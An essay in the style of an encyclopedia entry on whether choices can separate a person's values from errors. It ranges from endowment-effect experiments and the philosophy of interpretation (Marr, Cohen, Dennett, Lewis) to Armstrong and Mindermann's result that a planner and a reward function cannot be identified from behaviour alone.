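# Telling a person's values apart from faults in the brain that produces their choices

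## Values, choices and the levels at which a brain can be described

Telling a person's values apart from faults in the brain means deciding whether a given behaviour expresses what the person cares about or comes from a defect in the processes that produced it. Some cases are easy, such as a man typing "teh" when he meant "the". Harder cases arise in psychology, the philosophy of mind and economics, where researchers want to measure how well off people are by their own standards. More recently, they have also arisen in computer science, where engineers build machines that infer what people want from what they do.

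An experiment with coffee mugs shows why the hard cases are hard. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) randomly divided 77 students into three groups. The sellers received a mug and marked, for each price on a list from $0 to $9.25, whether they would sell it. The choosers received nothing and marked, for each sum, whether they would rather have a mug or the cash. The buyers marked whether they would buy a mug at each price. The median valuation was $7.12 among sellers, $3.12 among choosers and $2.87 among buyers. Sellers and choosers had the same options for what to take home, a mug or a given sum of money, but the sellers already owned the mug.

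Kahneman and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that sellers overstated their price from habit or that the forms confused people. In related experiments, they first ran markets in tokens that participants could redeem for a stated amount of cash, and people made about 91 percent of the trades that economic theory predicts. In markets for mugs, pens and binoculars under the same rules, the figure was 31 percent, and practice did not close the gap between buyers and sellers. In another version, a random draw set the price so that nobody could gain by misstating a valuation, but the median seller still asked $5.75 while the median buyer offered $2.25. An earlier experiment by Knetsch used no money. Of the students who started with a mug, 89 percent kept it rather than swap it for a bar of Swiss chocolate. Only 10 percent of those who started with the chocolate chose the mug, compared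 with 56 percent of those who started with neither.

It is much less clear whether anyone in these experiments made a mistake, and if so, who. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, a critique of the way behavioural economists measure welfare, grant that learning one already owns a mug is a poor reason to double one's valuation of it, and in that sense the effect looks irrational. But this leaves open whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. Kahneman and colleagues did not think either figure had to be wrong. They wrote that many such gaps, "far from being a mistake", come from a real effect of a person's starting position on her preferences. On David Gal's deflationary reading, summarised in Wikipedia's *Endowment effect*, neither side has a precise valuation, so there is a band of prices within which nobody has much reason to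 trade.

(One caution about the data. Each student gave one price, as a seller or as a chooser or as a buyer. Random assignment supports the claim that ownership raises valuations across the group. That a particular student would have named both $7 and $3 is an inference, though a reasonable one.)

The same difficulty arises in choices that don't involve ownership. Infante and colleagues describe a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers picked a free snack for delivery a week later. With the delivery time held constant, workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often. Being hungry now is no reason to want a Mars bar in a week, but the result doesn't show whether the Mars bar or an apple was the right choice.

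Their other example, the Allais paradox, has the advantage that one can write the inconsistency down. In one situation people choose between $500,000 for certain and a gamble that pays $2.5 million with probability 0.10, $500,000 with probability 0.89 and nothing otherwise. In another they choose between an 11 percent chance of $500,000 and a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million. Many people take the certain sum in one case and the shot at $2.5 million in the other. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, a person ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average of how much she values the outcomes. Let u stand for how much she values an outcome, with u(nothing) = 0. Then taking the certain sum means

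u($500,000) > 0.10 u($2.5 million) + 0.89 u($500,000),

and subtracting 0.89 u($500,000) from both sides gives

0.11 u($500,000) > 0.10 u($2.5 million).

That is exactly the condition for preferring the 11 percent chance in the other situation. So the common pair of answers is inconsistent with the theory, but the theory doesn't determine which answer ought to change.

Some energy suppliers sell the same product under different tariffs, and when the tariffs are complex, many customers fail to pick the cheapest. Infante and colleagues readily call this a mistake because the tariffs, unlike mugs and apples, have a ranking, by price, that does not depend on what the customer thinks of them.

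### The terms

A person's *values* are what she cares about, described without reference to the brain processes that realise it. A *preference* is more local and ranks one option above another. A *choice* is an act, and the only one of the three that a bystander can see. *Welfare* is how well the person's life goes, which may not match her values, preferences or choices. Infante and colleagues give the example of a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate for the sake of the child's welfare. The child is not mistaken about what it wants, because chocolate really is pleasant.

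The *machinery* is the set of cognitive and neural processes that turn values, beliefs and circumstances into choices. (Researchers who build learning machines represent the values as a "reward function" and the machinery as a "planner".) A *hardware artefact*, or bug, is a behaviour that comes from the machinery and does not express the person's values. Everything a person does comes from the machinery, including her most considered acts of generosity, so only the second condition distinguishes bugs from other behaviour. Finding the neurons behind a behaviour therefore does not by itself show that the behaviour is a bug.

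Even if values are in the brain, we can describe them without mentioning the brain. The usual explanation is that a single system can have several true descriptions at once. The best-known version of this explanation comes from the study of vision.

### Marr's levels

Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, proposed that scientists need to understand the nervous system at four "nearly independent" levels of description. Marr (1982), in *Vision*, used three: what the system computes (the computational level), the steps by which it does so (the algorithmic level), and the physical material that carries out those steps (the implementation level). He compared a mathematical formula for filtering an image, a piece of the retina that he believed does roughly what the formula describes, and a silicon chip that engineers at Hughes Research Laboratories had made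 for the same job. The chip and the retina have almost nothing in common physically, but they are alike at the computational level.

The University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* describes Marr's simplest illustration, a cash register. The computational level is the theory of addition, which includes the rules that adding zero changes nothing and that the order of the numbers doesn't matter. The algorithm is to add the least significant digits first and carry when the sum exceeds nine. The implementation is wires and transistors.

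A pocket calculator works in the same way. If you divide 1 by 3 on a cheap one with an eight-digit display and multiply the result by 3, it shows 0.9999999 instead of 1. This error comes from the algorithm, which keeps seven decimal places and drops the rest. The implementation is sound, since every transistor did what its designers intended. If a cracked joint in the display made every 7 look like a 1, the fault would be in the hardware rather than the algorithm.

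The levels let us say where an error comes from, but we called 0.9999999 an error only because we assumed that the device computes division. Someone could say that it computes "division cut off at seven places", in which case the answer is correct. We can settle the matter for a calculator by asking its designers or reading the manual, but people have neither, although some philosophers put natural selection in the designer's place and appeal to biological function.

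On one account of what the students' brains compute, the mug has some fixed worth, v, and a person should take the money whenever the sum on offer exceeds v. Sellers and choosers should then switch to taking the money at the same sum. They do not, so on this account the gap between them must be an artefact of a lower level, either the algorithm or the tissue. Perhaps the thought of giving up the mug grabs sellers' attention and inflates their price.

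Here is another account. People care about changes from where they stand, and a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size, say λ times more. A chooser, for whom the mug is a gain, switches to cash at v. A seller, for whom it is a loss, switches at λv. With v at $3.12, a λ of about 2.3 gives the sellers' $7.12. On this account loss aversion is part of what the brain computes, and nobody has made an error. (This treats the cash as a plain gain in both groups, which is a simplification.)

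Both accounts reproduce both medians, but they place the sensitivity to loss at different levels. Marr's scheme does not provide a way to decide between them, and was not meant to. Marr thought the levels were "not really" independent, because the algorithm depends on the hardware as well as on the task. He made an exception for the computational theory, which he thought was determined by the task alone. That view is sensible for vision, where researchers can broadly agree on what the task is, but they dispute what the task is when a person puts a price on a mug.

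### Competence and performance

A distinction from linguistics seems well suited to this problem. Noam Chomsky separated a speaker's *competence*, the rules she has tacitly internalised that determine what is grammatical in her language, from her *performance*, what she actually says. People often say ungrammatical things because they lose track of a long sentence or their tongue slips, but these errors don't show that their grammar is defective.

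In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen used the distinction to defend human reason against a decade of experiments that seemed to show people reasoning badly. Stich's *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (1985) describes several of these experiments. In Wason and Johnson-Laird's selection task, people see four half-masked cards and have to say which masks they must remove to find out whether every card with a circle on the left also has one on the right. In one group of 128 university students, five answered correctly. In work by Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people judged a man more likely to be a Republican lawyer than a lawyer, which is impossible because every Republican lawyer is a lawyer. *Reason and Rationality* sets out a pessimistic interpretation of such results, on which ordinary people lack the underlying competence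 to reason well about a wide range of problems and rely on simple shortcuts instead.

In rough outline, Cohen argued that no experiment could show that normal people lack a rational competence. He thought we ultimately justify a norm of reasoning, such as not rating "lawyer and Republican" as more probable than "lawyer", by appealing to people's intuitions about particular inferences, which we tidy into the simplest set of principles that captures most of them. A psychologist describing the competence behind those intuitions starts from the same data and idealises it in the same way, so she must arrive at the same principles. Cohen concluded that the theory of how people should reason is also the theory of their competence, so normal people's competence is rational and their errors in the laboratory are failures of performance.

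The argument is clever, and some evidence is consistent with it. When the card problem concerned sealed envelopes and the postage they need, 22 out of 24 people solved it. Dawes (2000), in *A theory of irrationality as a "reasonable" response to an incomplete specification*, notes that people are much better at recognising a justified conclusion than at producing one, as one would expect if they understood the norms well but applied them clumsily.

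But Stich found a gap in Cohen's argument. Competence in language varies. Korean and French speakers have internalised different rules, and so, to a lesser degree, have English speakers from different backgrounds. Competence in reasoning may vary too. If it does, Cohen's method gives many sets of norms, and he has not told us which is correct. If each person's competence were right for that person, even a very bad inference would count as correct as long as it fitted that competence. Going with the majority is no better, since most people may well misjudge statistics in the same way. Stich suggested that we defer to the competence of experts when we criticise someone's reasoning.

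Edward Stein's *Without Good Reason* (1996) challenged the other half of the argument, the claim that norms and competence rest on the same data. When we work out how people should reason, we can draw on philosophical argument and scientific theory as well as intuitions about cases. The norms then have sources that a description of competence lacks, so the two can diverge. This seems right to me about reasoning, where probability theory has plainly corrected intuitions that nearly everyone shares.

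We could extend this distinction to values by treating a person's values as the competence and the mug gap as an error in performance. Cohen's approach suits values better than reasoning in one respect. Differences in competence between people were a problem for a theory of correct inference, but people can care about different things without raising that problem. The approach suits values less well in another respect, because Stich could appeal to experts in statistics, and there are no experts in what a mug is worth to someone else. Intuition alone can't tell us whether the seller's reluctance or the chooser's indifference reflects competence, since both are sincere, so we need some further fact about the person.

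### What makes it true that someone values something

Suppose a friend of one of the sellers remarks that she "really" values the mug at about $3. What would make the remark true?

On the *representational* view, the answer is a state inside her head. *Radical Misinterpretation* (Elliott, 2023) describes the common picture, in which beliefs and desires are inner representations, probably in a sentence-like format, and each sits in a "belief box" or a "desire box". The boxes are a metaphor for the role a representation plays in producing thought and action. Anyone who holds this view has to explain how a representation comes to be about mugs, which might be a matter of its causes, its proper function or its place in inference. They also have to explain what makes it a desire and not a belief.

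If the representational view is correct, there is a line between value and fault, whether or not anyone finds it. Suppose the seller's desire box holds something that amounts to "mug, worth $3", and a flinch at the prospect of loss adds $4 to the price she writes down. The $4 is then an artefact. But her brain might instead hold two valuations, one that comes up when she thinks of losing the mug and one when she thinks of gaining it. Or it might hold none, and make up a price on the spot. The flinch is also a state of her brain that influences what she does, so a defender of the representational view has to explain why it does not belong in the desire box too.

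On the *interpretive* view, having a value means behaving in a way that makes most sense if we assume one has it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held a version of this view, and distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. We can work from its physics. We can take the "design stance" and assume that it will do what it is for, as we do with computers. Or we can take the "intentional stance", treating it as having beliefs and goals and expecting it to act rationally on them. According to the London Review of Books' *Dennett's Ark*, he would sometimes take the intentional stance even towards a thermostat. According to *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), any object counts as an intentional system if we can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming that it will behave rationally.

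This is a problem for the idea of a fault. If we find out what a person wants by assuming that she is rational, it seems we can never find her irrational. Dennett accepted something close to this. He held that we cannot coherently describe someone who falls short of rationality in terms of belief and desire. Stich thought this plainly false, because we can coherently say that the students who chose the wrong cards understood the question, believed their answer and defended it with some vigour. He proposed that we assume people are similar to us instead of fully rational, which lets us describe any error we can imagine making. Henderson (1987), in *The principle of charity and the problem of irrationality*, offered another solution, in which the assumption of rationality helps an interpreter build a first, provisional reading of people. Both proposals allow us to find faults in people again,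 and if the mug gap is an error, it is certainly one that most of us can imagine making.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argued that the beliefs and desires we ascribe in this way exist as patterns in behaviour. On his account, a pattern is real if it allows a more compact description of the data than a point-by-point list. The description may be imperfect, and whatever it misses counts as noise. Two observers may find different patterns in the same data, each with its own share of noise, and if both patterns do equally well, there need be no deeper fact that makes one of them right. If faults are treated as noise in this sense, what counts as a fault depends on which pattern one has picked out, and where patterns tie, there is no line between values and faults to discover. How realist this view is remains disputed. Millhouse (2021) finds Dennett's position unclear and proposes a stricter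 test, on which, roughly, a system has a pattern if a short program can compute the interpretation under which the pattern appears.

David Lewis's *Radical Interpretation* (1974) gives the most detailed account of what a good interpretation has to satisfy. Lewis asks us to imagine that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, down to the last particle, but nothing yet about his mind. He then asks how the physical facts determine what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Lewis wanted to know what makes one answer correct, not how anyone could find it in practice, and he listed six constraints.

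Four of them mainly concern language. Karl's attitudes should fit a convention of truthfulness among the people he talks to (Truthfulness). The meanings of his sentences should follow from finite and preferably simple rules (Generativity). His beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say (Manifestation). His beliefs and desires should be the same whether expressed in his language or in ours (the Triangle Principle).

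The other two bear directly on values. Under the Rationalization Principle, the beliefs and desires we ascribe to Karl should give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis hoped to spell this out in decision theory, and Elliott reconstructs a simplified model from Lewis's later work. Let P(w) be the probability Karl gives to the world being way w, and U(w) how much he values its being that way. After he has received evidence e, he should do the act b that maximises

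V(b) = Σ P(w | b, e) · U(w),

where the sum runs over all the ways the world might be. This has to hold for the evidence Karl might have received as well as for the evidence he did receive. If Karl is afraid of clowns, that is partly a fact about what he would do if the circus came to town, even if it never comes. In the mug experiment, likewise, it matters what a chooser would have asked had the mug been hers.

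The remaining constraint is the Principle of Charity, which Lewis adapted from Donald Davidson. Davidson sought to interpret a person as "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good" by the interpreter's own standards. Lewis's improved version allows for Karl's history. Some common set of basic values should yield roughly our desires when combined with our beliefs, and roughly Karl's desires when combined with his. So if Karl wants something odd, we should first look for an odd belief. The match is only approximate because upbringing can also alter basic values. For example, Karl may have learned to like raw eel.

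We need something like Charity because fitting the behaviour is not enough. Lewis came to think that many quite different assignments of belief and desire would fit equally well, and that we must use what Elliott calls principles of humanity to choose among them. These principles limit what it is intelligible to want. They rule out a basic craving for a saucer of mud, or a basic desire to have a long life only if one was not born on a Monday. They do not seem to rule out a basic aversion to losing what one has, which most people find easy to understand. A basic desire to get more money when the form has the word "sell" on it would be harder to understand. So whether the mug gap can express a value depends partly on how we describe what the sellers are responding to.

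Lewis can be grouped with Dennett only with a qualification. Elliott argues at length that Lewis took beliefs and desires to be real inner states that cause behaviour, and that the 1974 paper obscured this. On this reading, we assign contents to those states, as we assign numbers to temperatures, to keep track of their causal relations. A state's content depends on the role that the state typically has in creatures of that kind. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, gives the example of a Texas Instruments 58C calculator. A certain hardware state of the 58C means that register 17 holds the number 6099241494, because of what that state does in 58Cs generally. The state means the same thing even in a unit with a manufacturing defect that stops it from having its usual effects. Similarly, Karl might desire fame although nothing he does suggests it, because he is in a state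 that amounts to desiring fame in people generally.

This gives a clear sense to the idea that one person's machinery has gone wrong while his values are intact. It helps less with the mug sellers, because Lewis stressed that such cases have to be exceptional, and the sellers are not. Kahneman and colleagues observed these shifts across experiments with more than 700 participants. If nearly everyone values a mug more on receiving it, then that increase is part of what the relevant states typically do in human beings, and we cannot dismiss it by comparing the sellers with normal people. We can still call it an error, since Lewis required people to be only roughly rational, but we have to argue for that from the balance of the constraints as a whole.

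That balance may not give a unique answer. Lewis thought it hard to deny that sometimes no interpretation satisfies every constraint, and that different compromises are then equally good. His example was the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he refused to believe that two interpretations could satisfy all the constraints *perfectly* and still differ about what someone believes or wants. He wrote that if you prove that the known constraints allow this, "you will have proved that we have not yet found all the constraints". He called this belief a credo and gave no proof of it.

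In the postscripts, Lewis considered cases where the best schemes of interpretation tie. The person's attitudes are then indeterminate to the extent that the schemes conflict. The cautious option is to ascribe to her only what the tied schemes agree on, and the daring one is to ascribe everything that any of them does. Suppose two schemes tie for our seller. On one, the mug is worth about $3 to her and the rest of her asking price is error. On the other, she cares about losses and the mug is worth about $7 to her. On the cautious option, she values the mug at no less than about $3, and there is no fact about whether the other $4 is a value or a fault. On the daring option, she has both valuations, so her friend's remark is true, but so is the claim that the mug is worth $7 to her.

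## Why choices alone cannot separate values from errors

Perhaps the two interpretations of the mug seller fit equally well only because we have seen her name one price on one day. If we could watch her in every situation, with and without the mug, hungry and full, rich and poor, one interpretation might fit her choices better.

Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what people want, posed what he called the "easy goal inference problem". We have to find some reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what she would do after any sequence of observations. This is easy only compared with the real task, where data and computing power are limited. Christiano still thought the problem was wide open.

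The table makes it trivial to predict the person, but predicting her is different from helping her. Suppose a machine that holds the table orders snacks for a worker and types her letters. If it does what she would have done, she gets a Mars bar whenever she would have picked one, and her letters contain "teh" as often as before. Christiano pointed out that a perfectly accurate model of behaviour takes us only as far as imitation. To do better than the worker, the machine has to depart from the table in some places, so it needs an account of which entries are mistakes and which to keep. For this reason Christiano called the error model "the main affair".

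Checking predictions against data, the way engineers usually improve a model, doesn't help here because very different error models can each fit all the data when paired with suitable wants. A commenter on the online essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gave the example of a man who drinks coffee and has never tried heroin. On one account, he doesn't really want the coffee and drinks it because of some limitation or mistake. On another, he wants heroin, as his behaviour would show if he ever tried it, and his abstinence is the mistake. Both accounts can match everything he does, but a machine that used the first would help him cut down on coffee, while one that used the second would get him heroin.

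The problem is less severe in narrow domains. A driver going from A to B behaves almost rationally, so a simple account of her mistakes is accurate enough. Christiano doubted that this would hold for designing a city or running a company. He expected a model of human imperfections to be no easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. He also thought cognitive science was more likely to show that the question was badly defined than to answer it.

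### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put the problem into mathematics. Their person lives in a world of separate states. In each state she chooses from a finite set of actions, and fixed probabilities determine which state comes next. Her *policy*, π, assigns an action to every state, so it plays the part of Christiano's table. A *reward function*, R, gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1, and stands in for her values. A *planner*, p, is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. It stands in for the machinery, so it contains all of her skill, forgetfulness and bias. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with her policy if

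p(R) = π.

Researchers already had methods for inferring a reward function R from a policy π, known as inverse reinforcement learning, but most fix the planner in advance, typically by assuming that people choose the best action, perhaps with random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what a learner can infer if it knows the policy perfectly but not the planner or the reward function.

Consider a world with one state and two actions, taking cake and taking fruit. The person takes cake. Here are three pairs that fit:

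| Account of the person | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | Planner | What a machine should give her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake-lover | 1 | 0 | Pick the action with the highest reward | Cake |
| Contrarian | −1 | 0 | Pick the action with the lowest reward | Fruit |
| Automaton | 0 | 0 | Return "cake" whatever the rewards are | Either |

All three accounts predict the same behaviour, but they differ on what would be good for her. The contrarian is implausible, but we can also combine the automaton's planner with a reward of 1 for fruit and 0 for cake. This describes a familiar sort of person, who would rather eat fruit but chooses cake anyway.

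Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1 extends this to any behaviour. For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function, including R. So behaviour places no restriction on the reward function, and it excludes only planners that do not return π for any reward function.

The result doesn't depend on the planner that ignores its input. Suppose the person can have only three possible preferences: cake, fruit or indifference. A planner has to return either cake or fruit for each preference, so there are 2³ = 8 planners. For each preference, four of these planners return cake. If we ban the planner that always returns cake, there are still three that return cake for each preference.

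### Whether more observation would help

Some ambiguities in inferring a person's rewards are harmless. For example, adding a constant to every reward, or doubling them all, leaves her ranking of outcomes unchanged. Others disappear when we watch her in new surroundings. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from behaviour, cites a 2021 proof that two environments are enough to determine her rewards up to a constant, if the consequences of actions differ sufficiently between the two. But such results assume a particular form of planner. If the planner is unknown too, watching her in new surroundings only adds entries to the table of her choices that Armstrong and Mindermann's learner already has.

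*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) quantifies this kind of failure. Suppose two possible worlds produce exactly the same record of a person, but she would prefer action a₀ in one and a₁ in the other. Any procedure that uses only the record must name a₀ with the same probability in both worlds, and likewise a₁. The two probabilities add up to at most 1, so in at least one of the worlds the procedure is right no more than half the time, even with a longer record of the same kind.

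The paper lists three things that could separate values from errors: reliable declarations of preference, interventions, and justified restrictions on which worlds are possible. Christiano's table already covers interventions, since it lists what the person would do under any of them. It also covers declarations, because saying "I'd prefer fruit" is something she does. To use that sentence as evidence about her values, we have to assume that she is honest and right about herself. That leaves restrictions on which worlds are possible.

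*Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, the blog post that preceded Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, gives an example that closely resembles the mug experiment. A simple agent presses one button over and over. If an outsider presses a switch, the agent moves to another button, and pressing the switch again moves it back. The agent might want to press the original button, in which case the switch overrides its wishes. It might want to press the other one, in which case the switch lets it do so. Or the switch might change what it wants. Likewise, giving someone a mug might distort their true valuation of $3, reveal their true valuation of $7, or change what the mug is worth to them.

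One commenter replied that a retractable pen also behaves differently when someone presses a button, but nobody asks what the pen values, so talk of rewards might not apply to the agent either. This is a fair criticism of the example, since nothing about the agent suggests that it wants anything. It is less persuasive about people, because we have other reasons to think they want things. The post's author replied that many human values behave rather like the buttons and shift with considerations that we aren't sure are relevant.

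### Acting without knowing the reward

Perhaps a machine could remain ignorant of R and choose a policy that does tolerably well whatever the person wants. To see how well it could do, let V_R(π) be the total reward that policy π can expect to collect under R, and let V\*_R be the most that any policy can. The *loss* of π under R, which technical papers call regret, is

L(π, R) = V\*_R − V_R(π).

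In 2017 Tom Everitt and colleagues studied machines that receive corrupted reward signals. They proved that for every policy there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest loss possible for any combination of policy and reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the same bound to human choices.

The bound holds because for every candidate R, the opposite reward function −R is also a candidate. Suppose a policy π′ has the maximum loss W under R, and take any other policy π. Under R, the loss of π is V\*_R − V_R(π). Under −R, π′ has value −V_R(π′), so the best policy has at least that value, and the loss of π is at least V_R(π) − V_R(π′). The two losses add up to at least V\*_R − V_R(π′), which is W, so at least one of them must be W/2 or more.

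In the cake example, suppose that one snack is worth 1 to the person and the other −1, but the machine can't tell which is which. If it hands her the wrong one, the loss is 2. If it tosses a coin, the expected loss is 1 whichever snack she wants, and no other rule guarantees a smaller expected loss.

This is a worst-case claim. It allows for the possibility that a person wants the opposite of everything she pursues, but does not indicate how likely that is. If we had reason to think such people were very improbable, the bound would matter much less. A preference for simple explanations might seem to provide that reason.

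### Whether simplicity helps

In science, many theories fit the same data, and we choose the simpler ones. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a theory on which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Any observation that counted against this theory would also count against general relativity, but we reject it because the angels are superfluous. The choice makes no practical difference in physics, since both theories give the same predictions, but it does matter for values, because a machine acts on the reward function it picks. *preferences as an instinctive stance* draws a similar contrast with Dennett's intentional stance. We adopt his stance to predict what people will do, but here we ascribe preferences to people so that we can satisfy them.

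Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. If we add a short instruction to apply p to R, the program for the simplest pair (p, R) compatible with the person's policy, π, becomes a program for π. Another short instruction turns π into an automaton, whose planner always returns π and whose rewards are all zero. We can instead give a reward of 1 to whatever π does and 0 to everything else, and use a planner that picks the highest reward. This is the general form of the cake-lover, for whom every act, including a typo, is exactly what she wanted. Reversing both the rewards and the planner gives the contrarian. The shortest program for each of these *degenerate* pairs is therefore longer than the simplest pair's by at most a constant, c, the length of the added instructions.

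The reversal works for sensible pairs too. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

Suppose we have a sensible account of the mug seller that includes all her values and weaknesses. In another account, she wants the exact opposite and pursues it exactly backwards. This second account fits her behaviour equally well and differs from the first only by two minus signs, one on her values and one on how she pursues them.

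Armstrong and Mindermann proved both of these results, assuming the programming language can express the added instructions briefly. They only conjectured that the sensible pair is *more* complex than the degenerate ones.

A preference for simplicity leads a learner away from the sensible pair only if the conjecture is true. Suppose that c is 20 bits. Under the usual method for turning complexity into probability, each additional bit halves the weight of an explanation. The sensible pair could then be the simplest of all, with up to 2²⁰ (about a million) times the weight of the automaton, without contradicting what Armstrong and Mindermann proved.

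One of their three arguments for this is that a sensible pair has to contain a vast amount of detail about error. In experiments on anchoring, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of people's social security numbers, changed how much they would pay for things. An account of a particular person has to include how large this effect is for her and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also has to imply a figure for her loss in every state. The automaton and the cake-lover need none of this detail, because their loss is zero everywhere.

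Another argument is that people's judgements about rationality vary, so a sensible pair also has to specify whose judgements it follows. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People whom Slovic and Tversky asked about the Allais paradox disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Finally, thinkers have long looked for a simple rule for inferring values from behaviour, and nobody has found one.

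These arguments make the conjecture plausible, but showing that the sensible pair is complex isn't enough to prove it. The policy is complex too, because a human brain produces it in an enormous variety of situations. If the brain works by applying something like p to something like R, the shortest program for the policy might do the same, and then all the detail about error would add no extra length. The failure to find a simple rule is weak evidence, since people haven't yet found a complete theory of physics either. The disagreements are stronger evidence, because if several incompatible accounts of a person are all sensible, they can't all be the simplest.

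Even if the conjecture is false and the sensible account is the simplest, the reversed pair, which gives the person the opposite values, is still almost as simple. A program that picks the lowest reward can be as short as one that picks the highest, so simplicity may give us hardly any reason to choose between the two accounts.

### Objections

The complexity of a pair of planner and reward function depends on the programming language used to describe it. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that in a contrived language, the single character "0" could encode the sensible pair while every other pair needed a very long program. They exclude such languages by requiring that operations like negation and picking the highest reward have short programs, as they do in ordinary languages. There is still no agreed definition of a reasonable language. But a contrived language wouldn't help infer values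 from behaviour, because its designer would need to know the sensible pair beforehand.

Other measures of complexity have similar problems. If we penalise slow programs as well as long ones, the automaton is unaffected, since running it takes about as long as running the policy. If we require a simple reward function, the automaton qualifies because it has the simplest one possible, and if we require a simple planner, the cake-lover and the contrarian qualify easily. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but one could build new degenerate pairs by using the automaton in half of the states and the cake-lover in the rest.

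In the reviews published by the machine learning conference NIPS (2018), now called NeurIPS, one reviewer objected that the paper makes strong claims about human behaviour without any human participants, and that existing methods work well enough in practice despite the ambiguity. The theorems don't need participants, though the conjecture would benefit from evidence. Christiano had already granted that existing methods work in narrow domains.

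Another, more exacting reviewer argued that the bound on loss was essentially Everitt and colleagues' theorem, and advised the authors to emphasise the argument about simplicity instead. The reviewer also complained that the draft put no upper limit on the constant in that argument. If the constant is large, so many pairs count as "among the simplest" that the description means little. The authors' reply persuaded the reviewer that the sensible pair probably is complex. But the published paper still gives no figure for the constant and requires only that it be "intuitively low enough", and the calculation with 20 bits shows why a figure matters.

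Machine learning engineers penalise complicated models during training, which is called *regularisation*, rather than computing Kolmogorov complexity, which no algorithm can do in general. When Armstrong reposted his essay in a series on value learning, the series' editor, Rohin Shah, added a note saying that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to regularisation, but that it suggests regularisation would fail too. That seems fair, since the degenerate pairs are easy to describe in almost any format, but nobody has proved that a particular training method would settle on one.

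A reader of the reposted essay raised a different objection. He wrote that he had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, which surely ruled out the reversed values. Armstrong agreed that obvious assumptions, such as "people are not always anti-rational", can easily rule out any particular reward function, and even whole classes of them. But he said a few such assumptions would not be enough, because too many bad reward functions would remain, and excluding them all would more or less mean writing out the right one by hand. The reader thought that a few simple constraints and a large set of examples might be enough, and Armstrong wanted to see them spelled out. Neither showed how many assumptions are needed.

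### Normative assumptions

People constantly judge that somebody wants one thing but is foolishly doing another, and others often agree. This needs explaining if behaviour puts so few limits on what a person's values could be.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to human observers too. People who agree about someone's errors must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observing behaviour. These assumptions concern the reward function, the planner or both, and they let an observer choose between planner-reward pairs that fit all the behaviour equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann call them *normative assumptions* and compare the need for them to David Hume's claim that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

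Agreement shows that people share assumptions, but not that the assumptions are correct. A commenter on Armstrong's essay noted that markets and relationships depend on people reading each other's intentions, and another replied that we manage this mainly with people who resemble us.

Economists' traditional method of revealed preference rests on the very strong normative assumption that people choose what is best for them. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) assumes instrumental rationality, roughly that people value what they believe will help them get other things they value. If Miriam gets a flu shot, we can infer that she values being vaccinated, and therefore that she values not having the flu. One could also assume that a person who regrets a choice has made a mistake.

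The less we assume about how a person chooses, the less we can infer about her values. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning to act well, and assumes only that her average loss shrinks towards zero. By watching her, we can learn her favourite action in each state, but in general nothing about how she ranks the others. If we assume instead that she chooses better actions with higher probability, according to an exponential formula called *Boltzmann rationality*, we can estimate her whole reward function, with an error that depends on how often she visits each state. But this stronger assumption is less realistic because, as the paper points out, she would have to know the value of every action perfectly to follow the formula exactly.

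### Reading mistakes off choices

Economists had confronted the same problem a decade earlier, and some drew a more hopeful conclusion. Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), argued that choices can't reveal welfare even if we know people are perfectly rational. Suppose a woman's happiness with an outcome depends on what else she could have had. She would be happiest if someone imposed a painful death on her with no alternative, but if cake is available she would much rather have the cake. She will choose cake every time. Offering her a choice between "death only" and "death or cake" doesn't reveal what would make her happiest, because that choice already gives her a way to get the cake.

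In Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, choices don't determine a person's values because the planner is unknown. Here the planner is perfect, and the person's choices still don't determine what is good for her. The cake and death example is far-fetched, but there are more realistic cases. A man who always shares when he can may enjoy giving, or he may give out of guilt and be happier without the opportunity to share.

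Kőszegi and Rabin concluded that every judgement about welfare, including the orthodox ones, relies on assumptions that can't be tested by observing choices. They therefore saw no reason to insist on assuming that people are perfectly rational. Under a different assumption, choices can reveal both what a person wants and where she goes wrong.

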